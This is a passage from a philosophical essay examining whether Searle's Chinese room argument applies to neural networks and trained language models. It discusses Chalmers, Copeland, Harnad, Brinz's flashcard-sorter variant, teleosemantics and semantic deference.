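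The wall is a bad example for the same reason as the film of the turnstile. In Wordstar, pressing a different key would have put a different letter on the screen. Someone can match the wall's movements to a run of the program afterwards, but nothing about the wall ensures that it would have moved differently if different keys had been pressed. A system running a program has to respond correctly in every possible state, and Chalmers calculated that a program whose states have 1,000 components, with ten possible values each, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. We have no reason to think that an ordinary wall would respond correctly in all of them. Chalmers accepted that his computer was running a text editor and a clock at once, and that an observer could choose which to talk about, but the observer doesn't decide whether the computer is running them.

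Searle thought that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but that syntax would still depend on an observer. Preston says this is why Searle considered observer-dependence the more fundamental argument. On Preston's reading, whether a state has a certain meaning doesn't depend on any observer, whereas computation does, so computation can never be enough for meaning. Georges Rey objected that although physics doesn't define a logical "1", it doesn't follow that a "1" exists only for an observer. Physics doesn't define kidneys either, and people had kidneys before anyone observed them.

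If Searle is right about syntax, the machine itself contains only voltages, and its syntax is a description that people give of them. A running program then can't be *nothing but* syntax, so his first axiom can't support his argument as he intended. The third axiom, that syntax isn't enough for meaning, doesn't settle whether the voltages and their effects are enough. The encyclopedia mocks the idea that syntactic descriptions reveal what a machine can do. If we call a light square of bread "0" and a dark one "1", a toaster turns 0s into 1s, but nobody thinks this makes its ability to make toast puzzling.

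If Searle gave up the axioms and said only that strong AI has no clear meaning, he would also have to give up the Chinese room, since nothing would determine whether the operator runs the computer's program.

The new argument also makes the operator a misleading stand-in for a computer. He recognizes the shapes of squiggles and compares them with the shapes in his rulebook, so he has syntax and no semantics. Nothing in a computer recognizes shapes this way, because its transistors just change state. The operator could try to work out meanings from the shapes and fail, but no part of a computer has to attempt this. Searle might answer that a computer is then even further from understanding than the operator, since it doesn't have symbols. But that would be a claim about what voltages can cause, which nobody can establish by following a rulebook.

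## Does the argument reach neural networks, whose units are not symbols for things?

In a traditional program like SAM, a programmer decides what each symbol stands for, so that INGEST means eating. Connectionist AI uses neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by weighted connections, and a single unit generally doesn't stand for anything. Searle agreed with the Churchlands that he had designed the Chinese room with traditional AI in mind, but he gave two arguments that it applies to neural networks too.

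### A gym full of people

Searle first imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English. They carry out the operations of a network's units and connections, and together they give correct answers to Chinese questions. Searle saw no way for the gym as a whole to learn what any Chinese word means.

Copeland described how the men might do this. They hand each other colored counters, green for a connection that excites the next unit and red for one that inhibits it. The number of counters represents the connection's weight, and each man has a list of the people he must give counters to. Suppose one man hands out counters only if he receives at least three more green than red. If his neighbors give him one, two and three green counters, he has six green and hands out counters. If the neighbor who gave two gives him red ones instead, he has four green and two red, so he does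 nothing. To train the network, someone shouts instructions for changing the lists.

The gym is weaker evidence about understanding than the room. In the room, one person carried out every step and could report that he understood nothing. A man in the gym does the work of only one unit, so his ignorance is no better evidence than the ignorance of one of Cole's conscious neurons. Copeland thought the mistake of reasoning from part to whole was even more obvious here than in the original argument. Harnad, who accepted the Chinese room argument, rejected the gym for a similar reason. He thought the only way to check whether a system has a mind is to *be* the system, and nobody can be the whole gym.

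Searle (1993), in *The Failures of Computationalism*, replied that Harnad had missed the point, because he had never meant the gym to answer the systems reply. He was attacking the idea that a network will have the brain's power to cause mental states just because it copies some formal features of the brain, such as having many units that work at once. Cocaine affects the brain partly by interfering with how it reabsorbs norepinephrine, a neurotransmitter. Searle imagined the gym with messenger boys as the norepinephrine molecules, desks as the receptors, and wicked witches as the cocaine, pushing the boys away from the desks. He thought it would be silly to say that the gym then feels high.

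Harnad called the gym a caricature rather than an argument, and the cocaine example a red herring, since networks are supposed to model physiology, not pharmacology. The objection about pharmacology seems too quick, because cocaine works by changing the brain's physiology. But Searle is still relying on our reaction to a scene. Someone watching the molecules in a real cocaine user's brain would not see a high there either.

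Copeland also objected to a later step in the gym argument, which he reconstructed like this:

1. No player in the gym understands Chinese.
2. So the gym as a whole doesn't understand Chinese.
3. So the network that the players simulate doesn't understand Chinese.

Many people will believe the second claim whether or not it follows from the first. Copeland denied that this commits them to the third because, as Searle himself argued about simulated storms, a simulation can lack what the original has. Copeland made an exception for exact simulations, because an exact simulation of a computation is that computation. But he thought it absurd to suppose that people with pockets full of counters could exactly simulate a network with perhaps 10¹⁵ connections. Even if everyone now alive joined in, each person would have to manage more than 100,000 connections. If we stipulate that they succeed, we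 are imagining a world so strange that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about it.

This objection is less useful for defending today's language models. Copeland thought of networks as devices that transform real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The small language model from the earlier example has about one weight for each person alive, and its chips round every number, so a person can simulate it exactly by hand. Someone defending such models has to rely on Copeland's point about parts and wholes.

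### One step at a time

Searle's other argument uses the man in the room instead of the gym. One person can do, one step at a time, any computation that many units can do in parallel, so the man can do the network's computation by himself. Searle concluded that if the man doesn't come to understand Chinese just by doing this computation, neither does the network.

When the man simulates a network whose units all change at once, he has to work from their old states. Suppose a network has two units, A and B, and each takes on the other's state at every step. A is on and B is off. If both change at the same moment, they swap, so that A is off and B is on. But if the man updates A first, he turns it off, and when he then copies A's state to B, both are off. To get the right result, he must write the old states on a second sheet of paper and work from that. With enough paper he can do this for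 any number of units, and he then goes through the same series of states as the network, as well as giving the same answers.

Harnad made the same point with three rooms. In the first, a network's physical units work in parallel. In the second, a serial computer simulates this network state by state, and in the third, Searle does the simulation by hand. Anyone who thinks only the first room contains understanding must explain why parallel processing matters so much. Harnad knew of no such explanation and thought that, without one, giving parallel hardware special status would be as arbitrary as giving it to silicon. Searle said the example illustrated his point nicely.

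It is also hard to say which machines are parallel. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, notes that the answer depends on the level of organization, and that conventional digital computers can be massively parallel at the level of their circuits. Even a computer that runs a program like SAM may therefore do many things at once. Piccinini also argues that nervous systems compute nondigitally. If so, the equivalence between serial and parallel digital computers may tell us little about a machine that works the way neurons do, but it still applies to a language model on digital chips.

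However, the equivalence shows only that if the man and his papers together don't understand Chinese, a network doing the same computation doesn't understand it merely by doing so, and that if they do understand it, the network does too. Searle still has to show that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, neither do the man and his papers together, and Copeland's objection to that step is the same as before.

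In 1993 Searle asked supporters of neural networks what makes two networks the same, and he objected to each of three possible answers. If it is the computation they perform, the man in the room can perform it too. If it is their form, regardless of material, the gym full of people can have that form. If it is physical features such as voltages, the supporters are no longer talking about computation and are speculating about neurobiology. The second answer hardly differs from the first, and Searle rejected it as out of the question for empirical reasons, without citing any experiments. Still, he and Harnad make a good case that parallel hardware alone is no reason to exempt a network from the argument.

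### Relabelling the elephant

Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, defended neural networks against the argument without appealing to their hardware. He distinguished two things people often call "symbols". A computational token is the smallest item a computation operates on, and a representation is whatever in the system we take to stand for something.

In a traditional AI program these are the same. The programming language LISP has indivisible items called atoms, with names such as ELEPHANT and CLYDE, which a program can combine into longer expressions. Chalmers's example describes a circus with an elephant called Clyde. The program handles ELEPHANT as a single item, which we take to stand for elephants, but nothing about the atom itself connects it to elephants. If a programmer swapped ELEPHANT and APPLE throughout, the program would go through the same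 steps. The machine stores the atom as a string of bits, but the bits always move together, so any other string would work just as well.

In most neural networks, a representation is a pattern over many units, while the computation operates on the units one by one. A network with only two units is enough to illustrate the difference. It answers two questions by adding or subtracting the activations of its units, and a positive result means yes:

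| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Is it an animal? (unit 1 + unit 2) | Is it bigger than a person? (unit 1 − unit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 2 | 0 | 2, yes | 2, yes |
| Dog | 0 | 2 | 2, yes | −2, no |
| Apple | −2 | 0 | −2, no | −2, no |
| Oak tree | 0 | −2 | −2, no | 2, yes |

Neither unit stands for being an animal or for being big. If someone exchanges the patterns for "elephant" and "dog", the network will answer that dogs are bigger than people and elephants aren't. Changing the weights for that question won't help, because "elephant" is now (0, 2) and "oak tree" is (0, −2). Any weights that give one of them a positive result give the other a negative one, although both should be positive. Chalmers likewise claimed that, in general, exchanging two patterns stops a network from working properly, and that adjusting the weights to compensate disturbs its other representations.

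Chalmers then applied Searle's argument to each kind of "symbol". The individual units are meaningless, but connectionists never claimed that they had meanings. The patterns are supposed to have meanings, but unlike a featureless symbol such as ELEPHANT, they have an inner structure that affects everything the network does with them.

On this account, a system is "subsymbolic" if its computation happens below the level of its representations, whatever hardware it runs on. A network with one unit for "elephant" and another for "dog" counts as symbolic. A serial computer running a distributed network counts as subsymbolic, as does a man working through the same network with a pencil. Chalmers can therefore accept everything Searle said about serial and parallel machines. He also rejected the reply that Searle's argument is only about symbols and so doesn't concern networks, since a network's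 numbers are symbols in Searle's sense too.

### An axiom about levels

Searle could reply that all this is still syntax, and that syntax is never enough for meaning. Chalmers interpreted this axiom as the claim that nothing consisting entirely of rule-following can have meanings of its own. He used "meaning" as Searle did, for something that doesn't depend on a thinker's surroundings. Searle had written that he could have exactly the same mental states if he were a brain in a vat.

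Chalmers argued that the axiom, read this way, is false because the brain is a counterexample. Everything in the brain obeys the laws of physics. Whether a neuron fires depends on the signals it receives, not on what they are about, yet brains have thoughts about things such as elephants.

He therefore proposed a weaker axiom, that syntax at one level is never enough for meaning *at the same level*. The rules of grammar, for example, apply to words, and following them doesn't tell anyone what those words mean. The weaker axiom also covers SAM, because SAM's rules apply to the symbol INGEST, which is also what we interpret. It doesn't cover brains or distributed networks, where the rules apply to neurons or units but the meanings, if there are any, belong to patterns of activity.

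The brain is a less damaging counterexample than Chalmers thought. Searle had already said that brains think and can trivially be described as computers. He denied that they think *because* they compute. An example of something with both syntax and meaning doesn't refute the claim that syntax isn't enough for meaning, just as a moving red car doesn't show that red paint is enough to make a car move. Searle could also say that the laws of physics aren't syntax. They describe charges and masses, which have effects of their own, and a planet moves according to the law of gravity without running a program.

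But the brain is a counterexample to the principle that a system can't contain meaning if none of its parts respond to meaning. Searle can keep his axiom, but he can't support it by pointing out that a computer's parts work without regard to meaning.

Chalmers offered the weaker axiom only as a conjecture about where Searle's intuition is most convincing. If Chalmers is right, the axiom no longer gives us a reason to deny that a distributed network understands Chinese. We also have no reason to believe that one does, and he called it a mystery how meaning could emerge from syntax at a much lower level.

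Searle rejects comparisons with emergence in nature. Water molecules *cause* water to be liquid, though no single molecule is liquid. But strong AI holds that having the right program is all there is to having a mind, not that the program causes one. This is a fair objection to someone who thinks a mind is a program, but not to Chalmers, who attributes minds to the systems that run programs.

### Is the meaning in the pattern?

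Chalmers also suggested that patterns have meanings because of their rich inner structure. This is a stronger claim than the one about levels, and the two-unit network makes it look doubtful. Suppose we read the network's two questions as "Is this person male?" and "Is this person an adult?" The pattern for "elephant" now fits a man, "dog" fits a boy, "apple" fits a girl and "oak tree" fits a woman. All eight answers are correct, although nothing in the network has changed. The network's structure doesn't determine what its patterns mean, just as the rules of the machine that fitted both addition and multiplication didn't determine which one it was doing.

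Exchanging the elephant and the dog also proves less than it seems to. In the LISP program, the programmer swapped two labels *everywhere*. If she had swapped them only in the stored facts and not in the questions, the program would have output that an apple called Clyde was in the circus. Networks also allow harmless changes if we make them everywhere. For example, if we reverse the sign of unit 1 in all four patterns and reverse its weights, "elephant" becomes (−2, 0) and every answer stays the same. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out more generally that one can stretch, rotate or shift a network's space of patterns without necessarily destroying the structure the network uses.

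The relations between patterns matter, because no pattern resembles an elephant by itself. The pattern for "elephant" shares something with the one for "dog" and something else with the one for "oak tree". A traditional program also has such relations, but they are in its rules and lists instead of in its symbols.

Chalmers saw that supporters of symbolic AI could use this to argue that an atom gets its meaning from how it interacts with all the other atoms, as a theory called functional-role semantics holds. He thought this was their most promising reply and called it a coherent possibility. INGEST might then mean eating because of its place in the restaurant script, between ordering and paying. Chalmers added that it would make more sense to attribute the meaning to the pattern of interactions than to a single atom. But the representations would then lie above the level of the atoms, so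 by his definition the program would no longer be symbolic, and his weaker axiom wouldn't apply to it. If this reply works, SAM and a neural network differ in how much structure they have, and the axiom can't be used against either.

That difference may still matter. Chalmers conceded that a LISP expression has some inner structure: the expression for "Clyde is an elephant" has parts that correspond to parts of the thought. But nothing inside the expression reflects that it is about elephants rather than apples. In a network, the pattern for a thing can reflect any of its properties. If a trained network encounters a wolf for the first time, it may produce a pattern close to the one for "dog", and then much of what it does with dogs will also work for wolves. A program that had only the atom WOLF would need someone to add facts about wolves.

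*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) considers theories on which a system's internal patterns represent things partly by mirroring the relations between them. Such mirroring is easy to find. If neurons differed slightly in color, someone could probably match their shades to some series of things in the world, but nothing in the brain would respond to those shades. These theories therefore also require that the system's processing respond to the relations within the pattern, and that the match with the outside world explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but that wouldn't help to explain how the frog catches flies.

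The network with two units meets the requirement about processing, because its answers depend on how its patterns are related. But whether it is about animals or people depends on how someone uses it, which is a fact outside the network. A supporter of symbolic AI can say the same about the symbol ELEPHANT in a program that keeps track of a circus. So if use determines what a system is about, the inner structure of networks does not make them better candidates than symbolic programs for being about something.

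The task of a text-only language model is harder to identify. Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news doesn't spread and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks the model's task depends on how it was trained, and considers it a serious possibility that such models represent things in the world and not only words. Even that wouldn't satisfy Searle, who, according to Chalmers, counted a mental state as having meaning only if it was conscious or could become conscious.

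### Words at the edges

Language models seem to fit Chalmers's account badly because they take in words. The pieces of text they work on are also called tokens, but they are not computational tokens in Chalmers's sense. "Hamburger" has a number in the model's vocabulary, and that number is as arbitrary as the name ELEPHANT. If someone swapped the numbers for "hamburger" and "lobster", along with their rows in the look-up table and the final scoring table, the model would do the same calculations and give the same answers.

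But the operator who runs the model by hand works only on single numbers between reading one piece of text and writing the next. Those numbers are the computational tokens, and patterns over thousands of them are the obvious candidates for representations. Many pieces of text don't stand for anything either. Williams's example is "statistical", which a model might split into "stat" and "istical". Atoms that we interpret as words appear only where text enters and leaves the model, and Chalmers's argument applies to what happens in between.

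A language model takes its own output as input, so if it works through a problem in sentences, those sentences affect its answer. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language models demonstrate the power of subsymbolic architecture but also point to a central role for natural language, which is a symbolic system. Even when a model works in sentences, calculations below the level of words determine what it writes next, whereas in SAM rules about INGEST did. A defender of Searle might still say that the model is shuffling words, so that even the weaker axiom applies to it, but that would be right only if rules about words determined its output.

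Chalmers added, however, that a system is truly subsymbolic only if no one can redescribe it as doing symbolic computation at a higher level. Otherwise its units are just implementation details, like the bits that make up a LISP atom. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) suggests that symbolic systems help to describe the abstract problems that minds solve, while subsymbolic processes belong to the algorithms that solve them. Describing a network's task symbolically would not show that the network fails Chalmers's condition, which concerns its algorithm.

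McCoy and colleagues came closer to finding one. They approximated the patterns in seven language models by pairing each item with a position, such as "cats" with subject and "dogs" with object, and adding up the pairs. They could also change a network's behavior by editing these pairs. In one example, a network was given a sentence saying that the clever doctor helped the lawyer. When they moved "clever" to the other position, the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. Edits of this kind worked about 90 percent of the time in the language model GPT-OSS.

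Because the approximation was good but not perfect, they concluded that networks are almost, but not exactly, symbol systems. One of them, Paul Smolensky, had proposed this view in the 1988 article from which Chalmers took his account of connectionism. By Chalmers's standard these models are still subsymbolic, but only because the symbolic description isn't exact. It would be strange if a model's ability to mean anything depended on the errors in that description. The pairs also mainly capture which word goes where, and Chalmers had allowed that LISP expressions capture that much. Even a perfect description of this kind wouldn't explain what, if anything, makes the pattern for "doctor" about doctors.

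## Does it matter that the rules were learned from data and not written?

A pattern of activity in a language model might be about doctors because of where it came from. SAM's programmers chose INGEST to stand for eating, but training set the weights that produce a language model's patterns, so nobody chose what those patterns would stand for. Some philosophers think the Chinese room argument therefore doesn't apply to learned systems, since the room's operator follows rules that somebody wrote. Others think it still applies, because the origin of the rules makes no difference to the person following them.

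### How training sets the weights

At first the weights are random and the model writes gibberish. In the longest stage of training, called pre-training, a program gives the model a piece of existing text and has it predict the next token. In the earlier example with three possible tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the text continues with the second token, that token's probability should have been 100 percent, so it was 76 points too low, and the other two were 67 and 9 points too high. Raising the second score by 0.76 and lowering the first and third by 0.67 and 0.09 would increase the second token's probability to about 55 percent.

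The scores depend on the weights, so the program changes the scores by adjusting the weights. A procedure called backpropagation works backward through the layers and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the right token. The program then moves every weight slightly in the direction that raises that probability and goes on to the next piece of text. A model with 8 billion weights may be trained on 15 trillion tokens this way.

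Developers then usually train the model using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate its answers, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of answers they rated highly more likely.

In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, the writer Robert Wright compared pre-training to natural selection, since both keep the changes that improve performance. He added that backpropagation indicates which changes to a language model are likely to help, whereas mutations are random.

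A language model's rules are learned from data, but people wrote the program that trains it. That program is short and general, like the instructions for running the model, and an operator could follow it too.

### A picture from 1980

In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Kim (2026) argued that Searle's Chinese room no longer resembles the machines people apply it to. Kim called the trolley problem *structure-dependent* because the difficulty is in the choice between five lives and one, which is just as hard if a driverless car replaces the trolley. An *implementation-dependent* thought experiment convinces people through a particular picture of how something works, and becomes less convincing when that picture goes out of date. The difference is one of degree, and Kim put the Chinese room near the implementation-dependent end.

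According to Kim, the picture of the room depends on two premises:

- **The static-symbolic premise:** a designer wrote the rules in advance, nothing changes them during use, and the symbols have no relations except those that the rules state. "Mountain" is no closer to "river" than to anything else.
- **The internal-opacity premise:** nothing in the system registers or reports what sort of task it is working on. The person in the room follows his rules in the same way for a question about emotions as for one about geography.

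Kim thought that both premises fitted the AI of 1980 but that learned systems depart from both. Training gives their representations a structure that no one wrote, and in some experiments, models' reports about their own internal states depended on those states. Kim concluded only that anyone applying Searle's conclusion to learned systems has to justify it again, not that these systems understand anything or that Searle was wrong about programs.

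Kim also explained why the Chinese room has remained persuasive. The philosopher John Norton holds that thought experiments are arguments in disguise. If so, this one should have stopped persuading people once its premises no longer held. Tamar Gendler holds that imagining a scene can also produce intuitions without an argument. Kim suggested that picturing a person turning pages still produces such intuitions in readers, even though the picture no longer describes the technology.

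That is a plausible account of how people react to the room, but it is less clear that Searle needed either premise. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers questions, as the rulebook does. The operator doesn't know who wrote his rules, so he would understand no more if a training program had produced them. He could calculate that the representations for "mountain" and "river" are close together without knowing that either has anything to do with landscape.

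The premise about opacity confuses what the operator knows with what the system can report. Kim imagined the person in the room starting to say, accurately, that he was processing something related to emotions, and thought this would weaken our intuition that he understands nothing. It would if he knew what he was saying. But an operator running a language model by hand would do centuries of arithmetic and then write that report in Chinese, without knowing that it was a report.

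Kim also switches between the operator and the rulebook when rating the room on three dimensions of understanding. The room gets a high rating for subjective experience because the operator is conscious, but its ratings for capturing the structure of the world and for modeling itself are almost zero because they are based on the rulebook. The rating for structure seems too low, since a rulebook that lets someone answer like a native speaker would have to contain a good deal of structure, including procedures for arithmetic.

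### Maps, menus and hidden variables

Wright's more specific complaint about the rulebook was that the manuals in Searle's room only convert one string of symbols into another, whereas training builds a map of words, which he thought amounted to semantics of a kind. His 2024 NonZero Newsletter essay, *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, illustrates this with a simple map of animal words, with one axis for how deadly the animal is and another for how fast. "Rattlesnake" is at (8, 3), "scorpion" at (5, 2) and "tiger" at (10, 10), so "rattlesnake" is closer to "scorpion" (a distance of about 3.2) than to "tiger" (about 7.3). The map built by training has thousands of dimensions. *The God Test* (Wright, 2026) describes language models as "machines that invent machines that think", since nobody had to describe human thought before building them.

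However, Searle never specified what was in the manuals. If they include a language model's weights, they include the map, and the operator uses it to produce his answers. Wright actually disagrees with Searle about whether such a map is enough for meaning. Wright proposed that "understanding" should refer to information processing broadly like that in a person's brain when they understand something, and left open whether AI systems experience understanding. A system could meet this definition even if the operator running it understands nothing.

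In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Vladimír Havlík called neural networks empirical evidence that Searle's argument is invalid. He recalled that Searle had considered some abilities of the brain, such as recognizing faces, to be specifically biological, whereas neural networks now recognize things too and can run on ordinary computers. Havlík also imagined a system that responds to a request for a picture of a red circle on the sea by choosing from three colors, three shapes and three backgrounds. It can produce only 27 pictures, and it doesn't need to understand the words to match them with items on a menu. A network that has learned from examples can keep producing new pictures, each with a different red and a different sea.

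The abilities of systems that learn their rules from data are good evidence against Searle's guesses about what computers would be able to do. But the Chinese room argument already assumes that the program's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so engineers can't refute it by building a better program, however that program gets its rules.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, responded to the claim that a system trained only on text can't learn anything about meaning because the text contains only patterns of words. He replied that statistical analysis often uncovers variables that aren't explicit in the data. In an earlier method of representing words as vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" had roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", although nobody had labeled any of these words as masculine or feminine. So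 the lack of labels in the training data doesn't show that a model has learned nothing about meaning. Grindrod treated whether the word "queen" in a model's output refers to queens as a further question, because relations between words don't determine how words are related to things.

### The flashcard sorter

All these replies depend on training, which Searle left out of the room. Brinz (2025) adds it in *The Flashcard Sorter*, in which a man volunteers for a university study where people sort pictogram cards. He gets a stack of cards and two books, labeled MODEL and TRAINING.

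In the first phase, he receives a parcel of boxes each day and leaves one of them in the parcel. He uses the MODEL book to fill a new box with cards, based on the contents of the boxes he took out. He compares the new box with the one he left behind, then uses the TRAINING book to revise the rules in the MODEL book. In the second phase, he takes out all the boxes, fills several new ones and sends them back. Every morning he gets one extra card and again uses the TRAINING book to revise the rules. After the second phase, he no longer needs the TRAINING book and only sorts cards.

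| In the story | In a language model |
|---|---|
| A card | One number in a vector |
| A box of about 12,000 cards | The vector that represents a word |
| A parcel of boxes | The prompt |
| The box he leaves behind in phase one | The token that actually comes next |
| The extra card in phase two | A person's rating |
| The MODEL book | The trained model |
| The TRAINING book | The training algorithm |

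The police arrest him as a member of a terrorist organization. The pictograms were ancient Egyptian numbers, the boxes stood for words, and he has been giving people detailed instructions for building a bomb. He is astonished and protests that he was only shuffling cards.

The police have evidence that he understood. Boxes for similar words, such as "trigger" and "detonator", contain similar numbers. The number on the twelfth card in a box is high for words about men and low for words about women. When "trigger" appeared in a sentence about a radio detonator, he changed its box to resemble the one for "detonator", but not when the sentence was about an emotional trigger. The MODEL book is in his own handwriting, which shows that he learned the rules and didn't just receive them. The ratings came from people who knew about bombs. Some boxes from his training represented pictures of bombs and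 diagrams of their circuits.

Brinz gathered this evidence from philosophers who argue that language models understand or represent things. None of it shows that the man in the room lied, because he didn't know he was describing a bomb.

Brinz concluded that if the Chinese room argument shows that implementing a symbolic computation isn't enough for understanding language, it also shows that implementing a language model isn't enough. He didn't claim that the argument works against either. He wrote that his version has all the problems of the original, and he set aside the systems reply and the robot reply because they are objections to the argument itself, not to applying it to language models.

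The sorter's work is much less feasible than it seems in the story. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. For 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, a person doing one operation a second would need about 23 million billion years, more than a million times the age of the universe. But the argument would be no stronger if he could finish in a week, because he only does what the TRAINING book requires at each step, and no step requires him to know what the boxes stand for.

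A more serious difficulty is that the man doesn't learn anything in the relevant sense, because only the MODEL book changes. When a child learns Chinese, chemicals change the connections between neurons, but the chemicals don't learn Chinese. Perhaps the man is like those chemicals, and the whole system of man, books and cards has learned to talk about bombs. This is the systems reply again, and it is no stronger or weaker here than it was in 1980. Since it would also defend a symbolic program against the argument, it doesn't refute Brinz's conditional.

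Brinz's conditional could fail for someone who accepts Searle's conclusion about SAM for a reason other than the operator's ignorance. One such reason is Chalmers's weaker axiom, which rules out meaning only at the level where the rules apply. The axiom covers SAM but not a distributed network, so someone who relies on it can accept the conclusion about symbolic programs and reject it for language models without saying anything about the sorter. The conditional is right about the argument that starts from the person in the room, which is the argument most people have in mind.

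### Two identical files

To isolate the effect of learning, suppose two files contain the same 8 billion weights, but training produced one and a random number generator produced the other by coincidence. If each weight takes up 16 bits, the chance of this is one in a number with more than 38 billion digits, so it will never happen, but it is logically possible.

The two files run the same algorithm by any standard, and no examination of them could reveal which is which. There are three things one might say about them:

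- Neither system understands Chinese, as Searle would say.
- Both do. Training was then only a way of finding the right weights, and chance found them too.
- Only the trained one does. Its history then matters, and not its algorithm alone.

The second answer shows that several of the reasons for exempting learned systems have little to do with learning. Wright's map of meanings is in the chance file as well as the trained one, and so is the step from "king" to "queen". If these structures matter, a system with the same weights would have them however it got those weights, and a programmer could in principle have typed them in. The case for exemption would then depend on what the algorithm is like. The fact that people didn't write it would only explain why such an algorithm took so long to produce.

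Anyone who gives the third answer has to agree with Searle, against strong AI, that running the right program isn't enough for understanding, because the chance file runs it and doesn't understand. But his conclusion wouldn't apply to the trained file, which has a history as well as a program. Searle needed the premise that a computer has nothing more than the man in the room has. If history matters, that premise is false when a trained model is compared with an operator whose rulebook came about by chance.

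The flashcard sorter is a harder case for the third answer because Brinz has him train the MODEL book himself, so his room has the history too. Someone who thinks that history matters can't say that the room is missing anything. They have to say either that the whole system understands about bombs although the sorter doesn't, or that history gives symbols a meaning without producing anyone who understands them. Most people who have developed theories of this kind have preferred the second option.

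### Meaning from a record of success

A frog that shoots out its tongue at a speck of dirt has made a mistake. According to theories known as teleosemantics, this is because the frog's visual system has the function of detecting flies. It has that function because such systems helped earlier frogs catch flies and survive. A state of the system can therefore be wrong, and many philosophers think that nothing can represent the world without being able to get it wrong. Learning during an animal's life can create functions in a similar way.

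As Grindrod reports, Coelho Mollo and Millière applied this idea to language models in 2023. They require that the model's internal states carry information about things in the world through a causal connection, and that the model has acquired a function that involves the world and not just words.

They thought that language models meet the first condition. A model is causally connected to the city of Birmingham only through what people have written about it, but we are connected to Aristotle through old texts too, and we can still think about him. The second condition is harder to meet. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token, which is a task about words. Grindrod illustrated this with an artificial language whose expressions don't refer to anything. A model trained on a large amount of text in this language would presumably become good at continuing it, although its states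 would have nothing to be about.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested three ways in which a model might still acquire a function that involves the world:

- Human feedback can reward answers for being true, which requires the model's output to match how things are.
- A prompt with an example of a task can set a standard of success beyond predicting the next token.
- A model may learn the standards of a limited domain from its training text. GPT-4 could play tic-tac-toe without anyone explaining the rules.

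Grindrod objected to the first suggestion. Models such as GPT-3 were already impressive before feedback training, which is short compared with pre-training, and he thought it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether they have meaning. This objection isn't decisive. On a theory about functions, how well a system performs is separate from what its states are about, so a short procedure could give a function to abilities that a much longer one had produced.

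A bigger problem is that the people giving feedback reward what they *believe* is true. If most of them thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would move the weights toward "Sydney". The function that training creates might then be to say what raters approve of, rather than what is true. Defenders could reply that raters are usually right about simple facts, and that a frog's ancestors also responded to small dark moving things, which were usually flies. Teleosemantic theories have long had trouble deciding between such descriptions, and it is no easier to decide for language models.

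Havlík also questioned whether grounding explains why language models succeed, since they might be just as successful without it. The chance file shows that they could be, because it has no history of selection and succeeds equally well. So on these theories, meaning affects why a system performs well but not what it does next. The trained file names the right city because training changed its weights whenever it made mistakes, while the chance file names it by luck.

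The theories also imply that if chance assembled an exact copy of a Chinese speaker, none of the copy's thoughts would at first be about hamburgers, even though she would chat about them as easily as the original. Many people find this hard to accept, and Searle, who held that he could have the same mental states as a brain in a vat, would certainly have rejected it. Anyone who cites the history of trained systems to argue that the Chinese room argument doesn't apply to them has to accept this implication or find a relevant difference between the woman and the file.

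Learned and written rules don't clearly differ in their history either. SAM's programmers also tried out rules, kept those that led to good answers and changed those that didn't. If selection for success can give a system's states a function, it isn't obvious why it should matter whether a training program or a group at Yale did the selecting. Searle would say that SAM's symbols had only the meaning its programmers gave them. But people also choose the texts, ratings and goal used to train a language model.

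According to Havlík, Coelho Mollo and Millière declined to say whether language models understand language. Their argument is about whether a model's states can refer to things, so it could be correct without contradicting anything the flashcard sorter told the police.

### Borrowing other people's words

An ant crawling over a beach might trace the sentence "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand, but it would not have said anything about Nero. Grindrod took this example from Hilary Putnam and concluded that language models are not like the ant, although he agreed that pre-training doesn't give them mental states with meanings of their own.

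His reason was that words get their meanings differently from thoughts. A speaker can use words whose meanings other people have established. One account he considered, by the philosopher Gareth Evans, distinguishes the people who keep a name attached to its bearer from those who learn the name from them. Mary's family and friends know which girl has that name, and a stranger who hears it from them can then talk about her. Grindrod thought that a language model can use names as the stranger does, but can't keep a name attached to its bearer as the family and friends do.

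According to Kim, Borg reached a similar conclusion in 2025. On Borg's view, the outputs of language models have genuine meaning through "semantic deference", because they belong to an existing practice of human communication. Borg distinguished this kind of meaning from original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone else's meaning, and tentatively suggested that it may make no sense to say that language models understand.

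Training matters because it connects a model to a community, the millions of people whose use of words shaped its weights. The chance file has no such connection, so its first sentence about Nero is as meaningless as the ant's. The two files again run the same algorithm but differ in whether their sentences mean anything.

The idea that meaning comes from the community helps Searle's opponents less than it may appear to, because it applies to the Chinese room too. Whoever wrote the rulebook knew Chinese, and the operator's slips of paper contain good Chinese sentences. Searle didn't deny that these sentences mean something in Chinese, only that the operator knows what they mean. A tourist can likewise read a meaningful sentence from a phrase book without understanding it. So if meaning comes from the community, both written and learned programs can produce meaningful sentences, but this doesn't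 show that either kind of program understands.

### Cameras, pictures and tools

Some of Searle's first critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and working limbs. According to this *robot reply*, the computer's symbols would get their meaning from its interactions with the things around it.

In 1980, Searle pointed out that anyone who gives this reply concedes his main point, because they add causal relations with the world to the manipulation of symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands back move the robot's arms and legs. He doesn't know this and follows the same sort of rules as before, so he still learns nothing about what the symbols mean.

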